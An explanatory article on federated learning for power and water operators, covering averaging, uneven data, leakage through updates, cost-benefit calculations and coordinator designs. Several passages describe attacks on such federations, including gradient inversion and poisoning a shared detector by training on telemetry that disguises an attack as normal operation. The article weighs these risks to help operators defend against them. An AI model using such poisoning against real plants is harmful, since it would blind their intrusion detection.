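# Federated learning for critical infrastructure: privacy, resilience, and exposure to poisoning and inference attacks

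## How federated learning works and what infrastructure operators would use it for

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and standard form. They worked at Google and wanted to learn from the typing and photographs on people's phones without uploading either. Hospitals and banks have since taken an interest, and researchers now propose the method for organisations that supply power, water and other essential services.

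Organisations that train a model together in this way form a *federation*. Each organisation is an *operator* (called a "client" in research papers), and the *coordinator* is the party whose server sends out the model and combines the results.

Federated learning could help utilities learn to recognise cyberattacks without sharing their sensor records. A single water utility has seen few or no attacks, so it has little data from which to learn what one looks like. Twenty utilities have seen more between them, but pooling their records would create a single store that attackers would want to steal. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more precise physical damage.

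### One training round

A model, for this purpose, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the formula fits the records. Federated training does this in repeated cycles, called *rounds*, of four steps:

1. The coordinator sends the current parameters to the operators.
2. Each operator trains the model on its own records.
3. Each operator returns an *update*: the change it made to the parameters, or a gradient (explained below).
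4. The coordinator combines the updates into new shared parameters.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts a selection step before these because only some phones are idle and charging at any moment, but a federation of ten utilities can usually include all ten.

The standard way to combine updates is federated averaging. If operator k has n_k records and ends its local training with the parameter value w_k, and if all K operators together have n records, the new shared value is

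w_new = (n_1 × w_1 + n_2 × w_2 + … + n_K × w_K) / n

Suppose three water utilities with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return the values 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 for one parameter. Then

w_new = (1,000 × 2.0 + 3,000 × 3.0 + 6,000 × 4.0) / 10,000 = 35,000 / 10,000 = 3.5

A plain average would give 3.0. The largest utility raises the result because it holds 60% of the records. Averaging the changes and adding the result to the old value gives the same answer. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every parameter in the model. It relies on the record counts that operators report and can't check them because it never sees the records.

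Averaging only makes sense if the parameters correspond. All operators need a model of the same structure, fed with the same kinds of input in the same order, so plants with different sensors must first agree on a common set. The models must also start from the same parameters, so the coordinator sends these to everyone at the beginning of each round. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by training pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images, and averaging the two. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but it fitted the full training data better than either network did when they had started from the same ones.

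### Gradients, and why the number of local steps matters

A *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the model's error on some set of records would rise if that parameter rose a little. If a parameter is 3.0 and its slope is 2, raising it would increase the error, so training lowers it by the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter drops by 0.2 to 2.8. Training a neural network repeats this step many times.

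In *FedSGD* (federated stochastic gradient descent), each operator computes a single gradient over its local records, using the parameters it has just received, and sends it to the coordinator. The coordinator averages the gradients and takes one step. In *FedAvg* (federated averaging), each operator takes many steps locally before returning its updated parameters. The number of steps is the number of passes over the data times the number of records, divided by the batch size (the number of records used in each step). A utility with 6,000 records that makes five passes in batches of 50 takes 600 steps per round and returns only the final parameters.

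McMahan and colleagues designed FedAvg to reduce communication. In a simulation that divided the digit images randomly among 100 clients, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, while FedAvg needed 20 when clients made five passes over their own data per round, in batches of ten.

The difference matters at least as much for privacy. A FedSGD update is the exact gradient of a known loss function at known parameter values, so the only unknown is the data. McMahan and colleagues give the extreme case of a simple model that takes a list of words as input, where the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. A FedAvg update is the sum of many steps, nearly all of them taken from parameter values that never left the site, which makes *gradient inversion*, the reconstruction of training records from an update, harder. A leakage result for one method is therefore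 weak evidence about the other until the batch size and the number of local steps are known.

An operator using FedAvg can reveal its gradient even if it sends only updated model weights. With one pass and all the records in a single batch, FedAvg is the same as FedSGD. For example, if an operator receives a weight of 3.0 and returns 2.8, anyone who knows that the learning rate is 0.1 can divide the change of 0.2 by 0.1 to get the gradient, 2.

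### A few organisations instead of millions of phones

Much of the early work on federated learning assumed that the participants were phones. Avent and colleagues call that setting "cross-device" and the setting of organisations "cross-silo". They give typical sizes of up to ten billion devices for cross-device, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round, and two to 100 organisations for cross-silo. A device will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the devices in a round drop out. The organisations are identified by name, almost always available, and able to take part in every round.

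Reliable members make a federation of infrastructure operators simpler to engineer, but their updates are easier to track. A phone sends one update among hundreds or thousands and does not take part again, whereas a treatment plant sends an update under its own name every round, so anyone who can read the updates can compare the plant's latest one with its earlier ones. Each member also has more influence on the shared model, so one bad participant among ten can do more harm than one among five thousand.

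Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people with experience of federations between organisations. They found that adoption is still limited, and they suspect that researchers too readily assume that methods for phones also work between organisations. The interviewees came mostly from healthcare, finance and software platforms, and none is listed as working for a power or water utility, so even this evidence applies to infrastructure only by analogy.

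### What operators would train, and what the data gives away

Most of the proposed uses draw on *telemetry*, the time-stamped sensor and actuator readings that a plant or network records as it runs.

Detecting intrusions and other anomalies is the use that bears most directly on security. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors for water plants that learn from sensor streams, the states of pumps and valves, and the set-points in the control system. A common design is the autoencoder, a network that compresses a short window of readings and then tries to rebuild it. After training on normal operation, it rebuilds normal windows well, so a large rebuilding error raises the alarm. One of the paper's test sites, a scaled-down treatment plant called SWaT, has 51 sensors and actuators across six stages. The reason to federate such a detector is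 that a single plant runs within a narrow range, records few incidents and has almost no labelled attack data, so a detector trained there does poorly elsewhere.

An outsider with the same telemetry could learn how much the plant produces, when it is under strain, and at what tank level the pumps start. A competitor would value the production figures, while an attacker would value the pump thresholds and would also gain from knowing how far a reading can deviate from normal before the detector flags it.

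Load forecasting predicts electricity demand from past consumption. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) describes a scheme in which each consumer trains a model on a local device and shares the trained model with the grid operator. Fine-grained consumption data can show when somebody leaves for work and comes home, or that a company's power use has jumped before a major product release. The digital-rights group EFF describes a court ruling against SMUD, Sacramento's municipal electricity utility, which had searched 650,000 customers' records, including hour-by-hour usage, on behalf of the police. The court found that SMUD had breached its duty of confidentiality. Federated learning between utilities would not have protected those customers, because SMUD already held their data. To keep such readings from the utility, training has to happen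 in the home, as in the microgrid scheme.

Predictive maintenance estimates when a machine will fail. CISA gives a fictional example of a system meant to provide 30 days' warning of failure in an industrial generator. The system needs historical sensor readings and maintenance records. Those records show which machines are ageing and when a unit will be out of service, which a rival could use for commercial advantage and a saboteur could use to time an attack.

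In hospitals, the sensitive data is patient records. The European Union's *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing on data protection, cites a brain-tumour project in which no single location had enough varied tissue data to train a model.

Attackers do seek this kind of operational detail. *Launched*, the security company Dragos's announcement of its 2026 review of industrial threats, describes a group it calls AZURITE that steals alarm data, configuration files and other operational information useful only for disruption. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, a report on the same review, adds that several state-aligned groups began this sort of mapping during 2025. Dragos sells protection against such groups. The thefts it describes were of files, not model updates, so they are evidence that attackers want the information but not that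 they could get it from an update.

There is much less evidence on what model updates from industrial sites leak. In *Toward Realistic Privacy Risk in FL-Enabled OT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Imperatrice and Romano (2026) argue that these updates may reveal operating regimes, production cycles, maintenance conditions and process faults. They are building a smart-grid testbed, with real household and wind-farm data, to measure the leakage, but have not yet reported any measurements.

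### Two plants with different equipment

Operators' data also differ from one another, which complicates nearly everything else. The literature calls such data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). A plainer term is *uneven data*.

Suppose two water plants log their readings every five seconds. The tank at plant A has a floor area of 20 square metres, and the tank at plant B has one of 200. If inflow exceeds outflow by 20 litres a second, each tank gains 100 litres between readings, and the level rises by 5 millimetres at A and 0.5 at B. A one-parameter model that predicts the rise from the net inflow would learn a value of 0.25 at A and 0.025 at B. If the plants have the same number of records, federated averaging gives 0.1375. The shared model then predicts a rise of 2.75 millimetres at both plants, which is too low for A and too high for B.

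Real detectors have many more parameters and can learn to tell the plants apart if some input distinguishes them. Operators can also retrain the shared model briefly on local data before using it. The basic problem remains, however, because training at each plant shifts the shared parameters to fit that plant's equipment.

The effect of uneven data depends on the problem. McMahan and colleagues repeated their digit experiment with most clients holding only two of the ten digits, and the FedAvg setting that had needed 20 rounds needed 229. Another setting, with five passes over a single large batch, took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as FedSGD. But when they trained a model on Shakespeare's plays and gave each speaking role to a different client, it took 41 rounds, compared with 192 when the data was shuffled. They suspect that the speedup came mostly from a few roles with many lines.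 Neither experiment closely resembles a pumping station, so an operator should expect to measure the effect on its own data.

Uneven data also make it harder to spot a bad update. Many defences look for updates that lie far from the rest, but Nijsse and colleagues point out that differences in equipment, set-points and daily cycles spread out the honest updates too, so a malicious one may not stand out. Their experiments probably understate this spread because the team split one site's record into separate periods to create the members of each test federation, so all the "plants" in a federation had the same pumps and tanks.

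### Three claims that need separate evidence

Proponents of a federation may tell an operator that its raw data stay on site, that its private information stays private, and that it can trust the shared model. People often treat these claims as one, but the first does not imply either of the others.

In a properly built federation, raw data files stay on site, and an operator can check this by inspecting the software and the network traffic. This is valuable because there is no central store of telemetry for a thief to copy.

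Privacy in federated learning depends on what information the updates and the trained model contain. McMahan and colleagues observe that an update can never hold more information than the data behind it and will generally hold much less. That limit would still allow an update to reveal the entire dataset. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates attacks on the updates from attacks on the trained model and concludes that federated learning alone does not fully protect privacy during training. According to the European Union briefing, reconstructing the data is difficult and in most cases perhaps impossible, but organisations should not assume that updates or models are anonymous and should assess the risk when they design the system. A firewall does not solve the problem because, as Imperatrice and Romano note, it can detect that an update has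 crossed the plant boundary but not what the update reveals.

Even specialists can be inconsistent about whether model updates reveal private information. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) survey more than 200 papers on attacks and defences, and list leakage through gradients among the threats. Yet they write in their background section that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users".

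Whether an operator can trust the shared model also depends on how the other operators behave. The coordinator cannot inspect the telemetry behind an update, because keeping that telemetry private is what protects the honest members. In the earlier example, if the largest utility returned 40 instead of 4.0, the shared value would jump from 3.5 to 25.1. A change that crude would be easy to notice. A subtler kind of *poisoning*, described by Nijsse and colleagues, is to train on corrupted telemetry that presents an attack as normal operation. The update then looks ordinary, but every plant that installs the shared detector becomes less likely to notice that attack.

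## Deciding whether a federation is worth building

An operator that wants a better detector or forecast does not have to federate to get one. The main alternatives differ in what leaves the site:

| Option | What leaves the site | What the operator gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train alone | Nothing | Full control and a model fitted to its own equipment | The model never learns from other operators' attacks or conditions |
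| Pool data at a trusted party | Raw telemetry | Usually the most accurate model | One store holds every member's records |
| Share threat indicators | Descriptions of known attacks | Quick warnings, with no model to train | No help with attacks that nobody has described |
| Share anonymised or synthetic data | Altered or artificial records | A dataset that others can inspect and reuse | Lost detail, and some risk of tracing records to their source |
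| Federate | A model update every round | Learning from others' data without copying it | New software and contracts, possible leakage, exposure to poisoning |

Pooling has one security advantage over federating. A party that holds everyone's raw records can check them for poisoned data, which a federation's coordinator cannot do.

A company that owns all the sites can often pool their data without a contract. Nijsse and colleagues modelled their ten-member water federation on a single utility with several plants of the same design, and a real utility like that would need a specific reason not to copy the records to its own data centre. Privacy law can be one such reason. In *Entente*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) consider an organisation with branches in different regions, where the law may stop them from combining their network logs. In *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable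 with FLIP*, Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) write that hospitals often have no lawful or contractual way to pool data, so they must choose between federating and working alone.

An operator should probably use threat indicators whatever else it does, because they take little effort to use. An indicator might be the network address that malware contacts or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Industry bodies such as North America's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center circulate them, and a member can block a listed address the same day. But an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and stops a pump with a valid command may leave no such trace. Detecting that intrusion requires a model of how the plant normally behaves, which indicators do not provide. Official arrangements for cooperation can also end. Geller (2026), in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure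 security framework*, reported that the Trump administration eliminated the previous US framework in 2025 and that the Department of Homeland Security proposed a new one in July 2026.

### Anonymised meters and synthetic records

Anonymisation is a serious alternative to federated learning for household electricity data. One method, called microaggregation, sorts households into groups of k with similar consumption and replaces each household's readings with the group's average. In a group of two, if one household used 0.346 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in a half-hour and the other used 0.158, both records become 0.252.

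*Inferring the Hidden* (Radovanovic, Delgado Fernandez and colleagues) tested how much privacy this gives, using about a year of readings from 1,000 London households. The simulated attacker had the original readings, with code numbers in place of names, and tried to work out which group each household was in. With groups of five, there are 200 groups, so a random guess is right 0.5% of the time. The best attack placed about 40% of households correctly, just over 80 times the rate expected by chance. With groups of ten, it placed under 30% correctly, compared with 1% by chance.

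Larger groups made forecasts slightly worse. The average error of the best day-ahead forecast for a household rose from about 0.110 kWh with groups of five to 0.124 kWh with groups of 200. These figures leave out the accuracy lost in going from raw readings to groups of five, because the researchers used groups of five as their baseline. The attack figures are a best case for the attacker, who held readings for every household in the dataset and knew that each one belonged to some group. A supplier that only needs to forecast demand for a whole district could use large groups and may not need a federation.

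The method does not work well for plants. Ten water plants split into groups of five make only two groups, and the average of the levels in a small tank and a large tank describes neither tank.

Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones, are useful for building prototypes. Several of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees had relied on synthetic or public data because the owners would not release the real data. One researcher on a fraud-detection project could not even get the partner company's fraud rate and used common industry figures instead. Such a prototype can show that the software works, but it is poor evidence that federating will improve accuracy, since the developers had to guess how the operators' data differ. A generator fitted to one plant's normal records also cannot supply realistic examples of attacks that the plant has never seen.

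### Does federating beat training alone?

The most useful experiment is to train a local, a federated and a pooled model on the same data and test all three on the same unseen records. Comparing the federated model with the pooled one shows how much performance is lost by federating, and comparing it with the local one shows whether joining is worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues ran all three for intrusion detection on computer networks. Their detectors treat a network as a graph of machines and their connections, and look for unusual connections. The score below is average precision, which is 1 for a detector that ranks every malicious connection above every normal one and close to 0 for a useless detector when attacks are rare. Euler and Jbeil are existing detectors, and Entente is the team's method for combining updates. Each row has three clients.

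| Data and detector | Pooled | FedAvg | Entente |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpTC (simulated attacks), Euler | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Los Alamos laboratory logs, Jbeil | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Los Alamos laboratory logs, Euler | 0.0089 | 0.0010 | 0.0087 |

The Jbeil scores look good partly because the detector had the easier task of telling real connections from invented ones. When the task was to find the simulated attacks in the same laboratory's logs, even the pooled model was close to useless. The team's reported comparison with local models is also for this attack-detection task. The shared model beat each client's own model, but the scores were so low that the improvement has little practical value.

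The clients in these tests were clusters of machines that the researchers split from each dataset, not organisations. Each client was also given the connections between its own machines and those of other clients. Without those connections, Entente's score on OpTC fell from 0.83 to 0.01. Branches of one company may exchange enough traffic for Entente to work, but two water utilities in different counties probably do not.

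*Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) tests whether a model trained on one kind of attack can detect another, which is closer to what utilities want. The paper reports that a pooled model did this for 13 pairs of attacks and a federated model for only five. The federated count rose to 22 after the researchers resampled the training data to correct an imbalance between classes. How the data was prepared therefore mattered more than whether it was pooled or federated, and the 22 pairs are not evidence that federating is better.

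For electricity, the clearest comparison of federated and local training comes from *FedRSPO+* (2026), which uses data from 19 clients in PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States. The clients correspond to real service areas, such as that of the Pennsylvania Electric Company (PENELEC), but the experiment is a simulation. The researchers treated each client in turn as a newcomer with between three and 60 days of training data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They measured regret, which is how far a decision based on the model's predictions falls short of the best possible decision. When the newcomer had 30 days of data or less, the federated model had lower regret than the local one for all 19 clients. At 60 days, it had lower regret for 18 clients, and the local model did better for PENELEC.

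Studies of energy forecasting also show how much accuracy a federated model can lose compared with one trained on pooled data. In *FedCCL* (2025), the federated model's error in predicting power was 6.59%, compared with 6.24% for a model that had all the pooled data from the start and 6.73% for a pooled model that received its data gradually, as a real one would. In *On Electric Vehicle Energy Demand Forecasting and the Effect of Federated Learning* (2026), a pooled model made of decision trees was the most accurate on every dataset, and the federated models came close on only some of them.

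Nobody seems to have done this kind of comparison across separate water utilities. Nijsse and colleagues compare federations with and without attackers, so their results don't show whether a plant would have done just as well alone.

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models to local and centralized* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 health studies published up to March 2024, with 8,149 comparisons. Most of the evidence concerns diagnosis, and the review counts both federated learning and a few related methods as "decentralised". Decentralised models beat local ones in 83% of comparisons of accuracy. Models trained on pooled data beat decentralised ones in 78% of comparisons of accuracy and similar measures, but in only 51% of comparisons of how well the models ranked patients by risk.

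The review also reports a median gain over local training of 7.6 to 27 percentage points, depending on the measure. An operator should not expect that much, because the figure excludes cases where the local model already scored at least 0.80 and cases where the decentralised model failed to reach 0.80.

These results make it likely that a federation will help an operator with little data of its own. They are much weaker evidence that it will help an operator with years of records. They do not settle whether it helps with industrial intrusion detection, where tests so far have used only parts of a few datasets.

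### Who runs one today

A federation described as "deployed" may be an announcement, a pilot, software that is installed but unused, or a production system that people rely on in their routine work. Only the last is good evidence that a federation is worth building.

Phone keyboards are the mature use of federated learning. In *FL-APU*, Stricker, Peregrina Pérez and colleagues (2025) cite Google's Gboard, which uses it to improve word suggestions. They point out that Gboard is a poor model for utilities because Google runs the server, decides how training works and gets most of the benefit, while users have no say. A federation of companies has to negotiate these terms, and each company has to gain enough to stay.

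Hospitals come next, although more have installed the software than have trained models with it. Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that RACOON, a German imaging network, has put its platform in all 38 of the country's university clinics, but the federated training described in detail involved six. CODA, a platform in Québec, covers nine hospitals and more than a million patients. Garcia-Dias and colleagues' own demonstration connected two sites, one in Britain and one in Thailand, and used synthetic chest X-rays. Federated learning has some production use in healthcare. Kuo and colleagues place six of their nine healthcare interviewees at the production stage, but they do not identify the projects, so the six may not represent six separate systems.

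In banking, the public evidence comes mostly from trials. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has announced trials of federated fraud detection with member banks. Of the three finance interviewees in the study by Kuo and colleagues, one was at the production stage. That person described matching up data formats within the company and said the team had not yet done this with outside organizations.

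3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks, added federated training to its network data analytics function in Release 18. This function collects measurements from the network and predicts things such as load. The specification lets one instance of the function coordinate training while others act as clients, and all the instances can belong to one carrier. Equipment makers can build the feature from the standard, but the standard does not show that any carrier has turned it on or that rival carriers train together.

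The electricity sector has at least one pilot with real companies. The German project FederatedForecasts brings together several energy providers, with a trusted third party as coordinator, to improve short-term forecasts of wind and solar generation. Stricker and colleagues, who work on the project, describe a prototype phase and wrote in 2024 that public examples of federations between companies were still missing. In the water sector, the published work uses testbeds and simulations.

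There appears to be no public account of an electricity or water operator relying on a federated model in production, though utilities have little reason to publicise their security systems, so an unreported case may exist. The closest example from sensitive facilities is in *From Pilots to Production* (2026), which describes operational federated training of a language model across three US National Nuclear Security Administration laboratories. Because these laboratories answer to the same agency, they avoid much of the bargaining that separate utilities would face.

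### What it takes to set one up

The obstacles are mostly organisational. Kuo and colleagues found that members first have to agree on file formats and on what to call each quantity, and that even showing another company a description of one's data can require extra approval. All the projects they heard about relied on existing relationships and legal contracts, and every deployed one had a single trusted coordinator. One researcher said a project failed because the researchers wanted the product more than the company did.

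Security staff will also have demands about how the coordinator and members connect. In FederatedForecasts, the companies' security officers ruled out a virtual private network between them because it could give an intruder access to the company network. They also refused to let an outside server send any message that starts an operation inside the company. The usual solution is for the member's software to contact the coordinator to check for work, as the hospital platform of Garcia-Dias and colleagues does.

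Mistakes are harder to find when nobody can look at all the data. An error in that platform's image preparation once fed the model sideways X-rays, which lowered every score without producing an error message.

Testing the design against attack adds to the cost, as do encryption and legal work. In NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics says that each new system has many custom parts and that every part needs its own threat testing. He considers it easier to design a new federated system than to test one by attacking it. An operator that budgets only for the training software will therefore underestimate the cost, perhaps badly.

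### How large a gain justifies the exposure?

No single percentage works for everyone, but an operator can calculate its own. For an attack detector, the smallest worthwhile gain over training alone is

gain needed = (C + L) / (N × D)

Here C is the yearly cost of taking part, beyond the cost of a local model. L is the expected yearly loss from the new exposure, including leaked information and poisoning. N is the number of attacks per year that the detector might catch, and D is the average loss that catching one prevents. The gain is the increase in the share of attacks caught, with both detectors set to the same rate of false alarms.

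Suppose a utility expects one serious attack every five years (N = 0.2) and would save $5 million by catching it (D = $5 million). N × D is then $1 million a year. If taking part costs $150,000 a year and the utility estimates the expected loss from exposure at $50,000 a year, the federation must raise the detection rate by at least 200,000 / 1,000,000, or 20 percentage points, to break even. If a local detector catches half of attacks, the federated one would have to catch at least 70%. These inputs are invented, and an operator's own will be uncertain, especially N.

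L is even harder to estimate, because there are hardly any measurements of what industrial updates leak. The utility can instead work out how large L would have to be to cancel the gain from joining. If a trial shows a gain of 30 points, the benefit is $300,000 a year, which leaves $150,000 after costs. The utility's security staff then only have to judge whether the exposure could plausibly cost more than $150,000 a year on average. If the gain is only 10 points, the benefit is $100,000, which is less than the cost of taking part, so the utility can decline without estimating the leakage.

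Forecasting works the same way, except that the benefit arrives every day. Suppose that errors in demand forecasts cost a supplier $2 million a year in electricity bought at short notice, and that this cost is proportional to the error. Cutting the error from 7% to 6.5% would save about $143,000 a year, not quite enough to cover the same $150,000.

To get the numbers for this calculation, an operator can proceed as follows:

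1. Check whether one organisation already owns the data or may lawfully hold it. If so, pool the data there unless the risk of theft from a single store is unacceptable.
2. Train the best possible local model on growing amounts of data. If the error has stopped falling, more records of the same kind will not help, and the case for federating rests on attacks or conditions that only other operators have seen.
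3. Run a trial that compares local, federated and, where possible, pooled training. Old records that members are willing to release are better for this than synthetic ones. Keep back whole types of attack from one member's training data, and test whether the others' data help to detect them.
4. Calculate the gain for each operator separately, on its own most recent data and over several runs. An average would have hidden PENELEC's loss.
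5. Join only if the gain exceeds the operator's own threshold by more than the variation between runs.

The fourth step can rule out a federation that seemed worth building. Small operators usually have the most to gain, while the largest one contributes the most data. Kuo and colleagues heard complaints about this imbalance. If the largest member's gain falls below its threshold, it has good reason to leave, and the remaining members have to repeat the calculation without its data.

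A federation is the wrong choice for a company whose sites could share a database, and for operators who mainly want early warning of known attackers, since sharing indicators does that at much lower cost. It is also wrong for plants whose sensors and processes differ too much to feed the same model. Direct competitors who cannot agree on a coordinator should not start, because every federation in production that Kuo and colleagues heard about depended on one that everybody trusted. An operator without staff to test each new version of the shared model should keep its local detector, even if the trial went well, because it would be installing a model that other companies can alter and that it cannot check.

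## Choosing who coordinates and listing who could attack

Operators that decide to federate must next choose who combines their updates. This choice determines who can read each operator's updates and what stops working when a machine fails.

In a hypothetical example, ten water utilities train a shared anomaly detector. Each has 10,000 training records and takes part in every round, so federated averaging gives each a weight of 10%. Each installs the finished detector at its own plant, where the detector raises alarms without contacting anyone else.

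In a federation of ten utilities, one compromised utility is 10% of the participants. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker would need 100,000 devices to reach the same share. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, call attacker shares of 20 to 50% impractical for federations of devices, but two compromised utilities would make up 20% of a ten-member federation. They calculate that if a server picks a tenth of its clients at random each round, a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking part five rounds in a row, whereas a compromised utility takes part in every round.

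The 10% weight also depends on the utilities reporting their record counts honestly. If a compromised utility claims 90,000 records while the other nine report 10,000 each, it gets half the total weight. The ten utilities can prevent this by agreeing on equal weights.

### One central coordinator

In the standard design, all ten utilities connect to one coordinator. It sees every update under the sender's name unless the federation uses *secure aggregation*, cryptography that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. The coordinator may also receive other data. In the hospital platform that Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe, sites send record counts, performance figures for each round and execution logs to the hub. At a water plant, a sudden drop in the performance figures could reveal that something unusual had happened.

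If the coordinator's server fails, training stops. *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) lists hardware faults, network outages and attacks as possible causes. A short interruption does the ten utilities little harm, because the installed detectors keep working and only the next version arrives late. A spare server with a copy of the latest model would shorten the delay.

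Garcia-Dias and colleagues chose a hub, knowing it was a single point of failure, because it gave them one place to record each site's approvals and monitor the federation, and left small sites with less to run. They add that a larger group of equal partners might reasonably choose differently. Kuo and colleagues found that the coordinator is usually the member that leads the consortium. One interviewee at such an organisation said that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients".

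If one of the ten utilities coordinates, an intruder there can both read the other nine utilities' updates and poison the model. Giving the role to a separate body, such as an industry association, keeps those two abilities apart.

### Regional coordinators under a central one

A larger federation can add regional coordinators, each of which combines the updates from the utilities in its region and forwards only the result to the central coordinator. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes a version in which each level runs a set number of rounds.

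The regional coordinator still sees individual updates, but the central one does not. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) gives the example of banks grouped by country, where an observer above the regional level never sees an individual bank's update. This protection depends on region size. If the ten utilities form regions of six, three and one, the third region's combined update is the update of its only member. The central coordinator must also weight regions by their records or members, because a plain average of the three regions would raise the lone utility's weight from 10% to 33%.

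Sources disagree about whether the extra layer of regional servers makes a federation more resilient. *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning* (2025) says it does, but that it requires a strict and often unrealistic network layout. *HEAL* (2026), which proposes a rival design, says federated learning with one hub or several cannot cope with crashes. They differ partly on what counts as failure. A regional server crash disconnects only that region's utilities. If the central server crashes, each region can continue training among its own members, but the regions stop learning from one another.

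With only ten members, a regional layer mainly makes sense where a national border or an existing regional body already divides the group.

### Direct exchange between operators

The third design has no coordinator. Each utility trains locally, sends its model to a few chosen partners, called neighbours, and averages their models with its own. Information reaches the other utilities indirectly over several rounds.

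An update weakens as it passes from one participant to the next in peer-to-peer learning. In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) consider five participants in a chain. An update from one end passes through three averages of three models and a final average of two, so it arrives at the other end with 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/54 of its original strength.

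Without a central coordinator, no single failure stops all training. If the ten utilities form a ring, the other nine can continue after one machine fails, but if two machines that are not next to each other fail, the remaining eight split into two groups that can no longer communicate. Connecting every pair avoids this but takes 45 links, compared with ten for a central coordinator.

The choice between a hub and direct exchange affects privacy because it determines how many organisations can read a utility's updates. If a utility exchanges updates directly with four neighbours, four organisations can read them instead of one. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe the choice as a matter of governance and operations, not privacy, because raw data stay on site either way, but this reasoning leaves out the updates.

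Researchers disagree about whether direct exchange between participants is better or worse for privacy. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that it has no security advantage and lets any participant become as powerful as a central server. In *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning*, Ji, Heusdens and colleagues (2024) reply that direct exchange generally leaks less when no fully trusted server is available. By their formula, an attacker connected to four of the nine other participants learns on average 4/9 as much as a coordinator that reads every update.

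The two papers assume different attackers. Pasquini and colleagues consider a dishonest member, who sees only the combined result in a central design but sees its neighbours' individual updates in direct exchange. Ji and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server in the central design. They also rank a central design with secure aggregation as at least as private as any alternative, which fits the earlier paper's findings. Both teams tested their attacks on images, and Ji and colleagues' proof assumes that all participants' gradients follow the same distribution, so neither result measures leakage from plant telemetry that differs between participants.

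Direct exchange also gives a poisoner more influence over its neighbours. A utility that averages its own model with four others gives a compromised neighbour a weight of 20%, twice its weight in a central design. The attacker can also send each neighbour a different model, and nobody sees all ten utilities' models to compare them. *Don't Reach for the Stars* (2025) points out that in a central design the server is responsible for filtering out faulty updates. With direct exchange, every utility would have to do this itself.

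Some designs rotate the coordinator's role instead. *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) describes a design that assigns the role to a random participant each round. This removes the permanent single point of failure but lets each round's coordinator read all the updates. If one of ten utilities is compromised, it has a 99.5% chance of coordinating at least once within 50 rounds.

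For most infrastructure operators, a central coordinator, preferably with secure aggregation, is a better choice than direct exchange. Direct exchange spares a group from having to agree on a coordinator, but it requires each operator to trust several others with its updates. It may also be impossible to install. Security officers in the FederatedForecasts project ruled out a private network between the companies, and officers like them would probably reject direct links too.

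### When an operator drops out

In ordinary federated training, the next round starts only after every update has arrived, so one utility that fails to send its update can delay the other nine. The coordinator usually sets a deadline and averages the updates it has received by then.

Leaving out a participant changes the result. In the earlier example of three utilities, the average was 3.5, but without the largest utility it is (1,000 × 2.0 + 3,000 × 3.0) / 4,000 = 2.75. *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which the effect on the model depended significantly on when a participant dropped out and what data it held. The test results could also look too good if the evaluation leaves out that participant's data. If the only one of the ten utilities that treats seawater drops out, the average test score of the other nine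 may rise while the detector gets worse at recognising attacks on desalination plants. The coordinator should therefore keep reporting which members each score covers.

The coordination structure determines how many operators drop out together. If a regional server fails, its whole region drops out at once. When utilities exchange model updates directly, the loss of one affects its neighbours first.

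When an operator leaves for good, its past updates remain part of the shared model. Three of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees wanted guarantees that a departing member could withdraw its contribution. This is possible with methods that train separate models and merge them once, because the group can subtract the departing member's model. With ordinary training over many rounds, the remaining members would have to restart training.

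### Is a federation more resilient than a central database?

Proponents often say that federated learning is more secure, and they are right about theft of raw data, since there is no central store to steal. According to the European Union briefing, one breach of a federation is very unlikely to expose all the personal data used in training. The briefing also warns that a federation has more models and transfers to defend, and that an attack on the weakest link can endanger the whole system.

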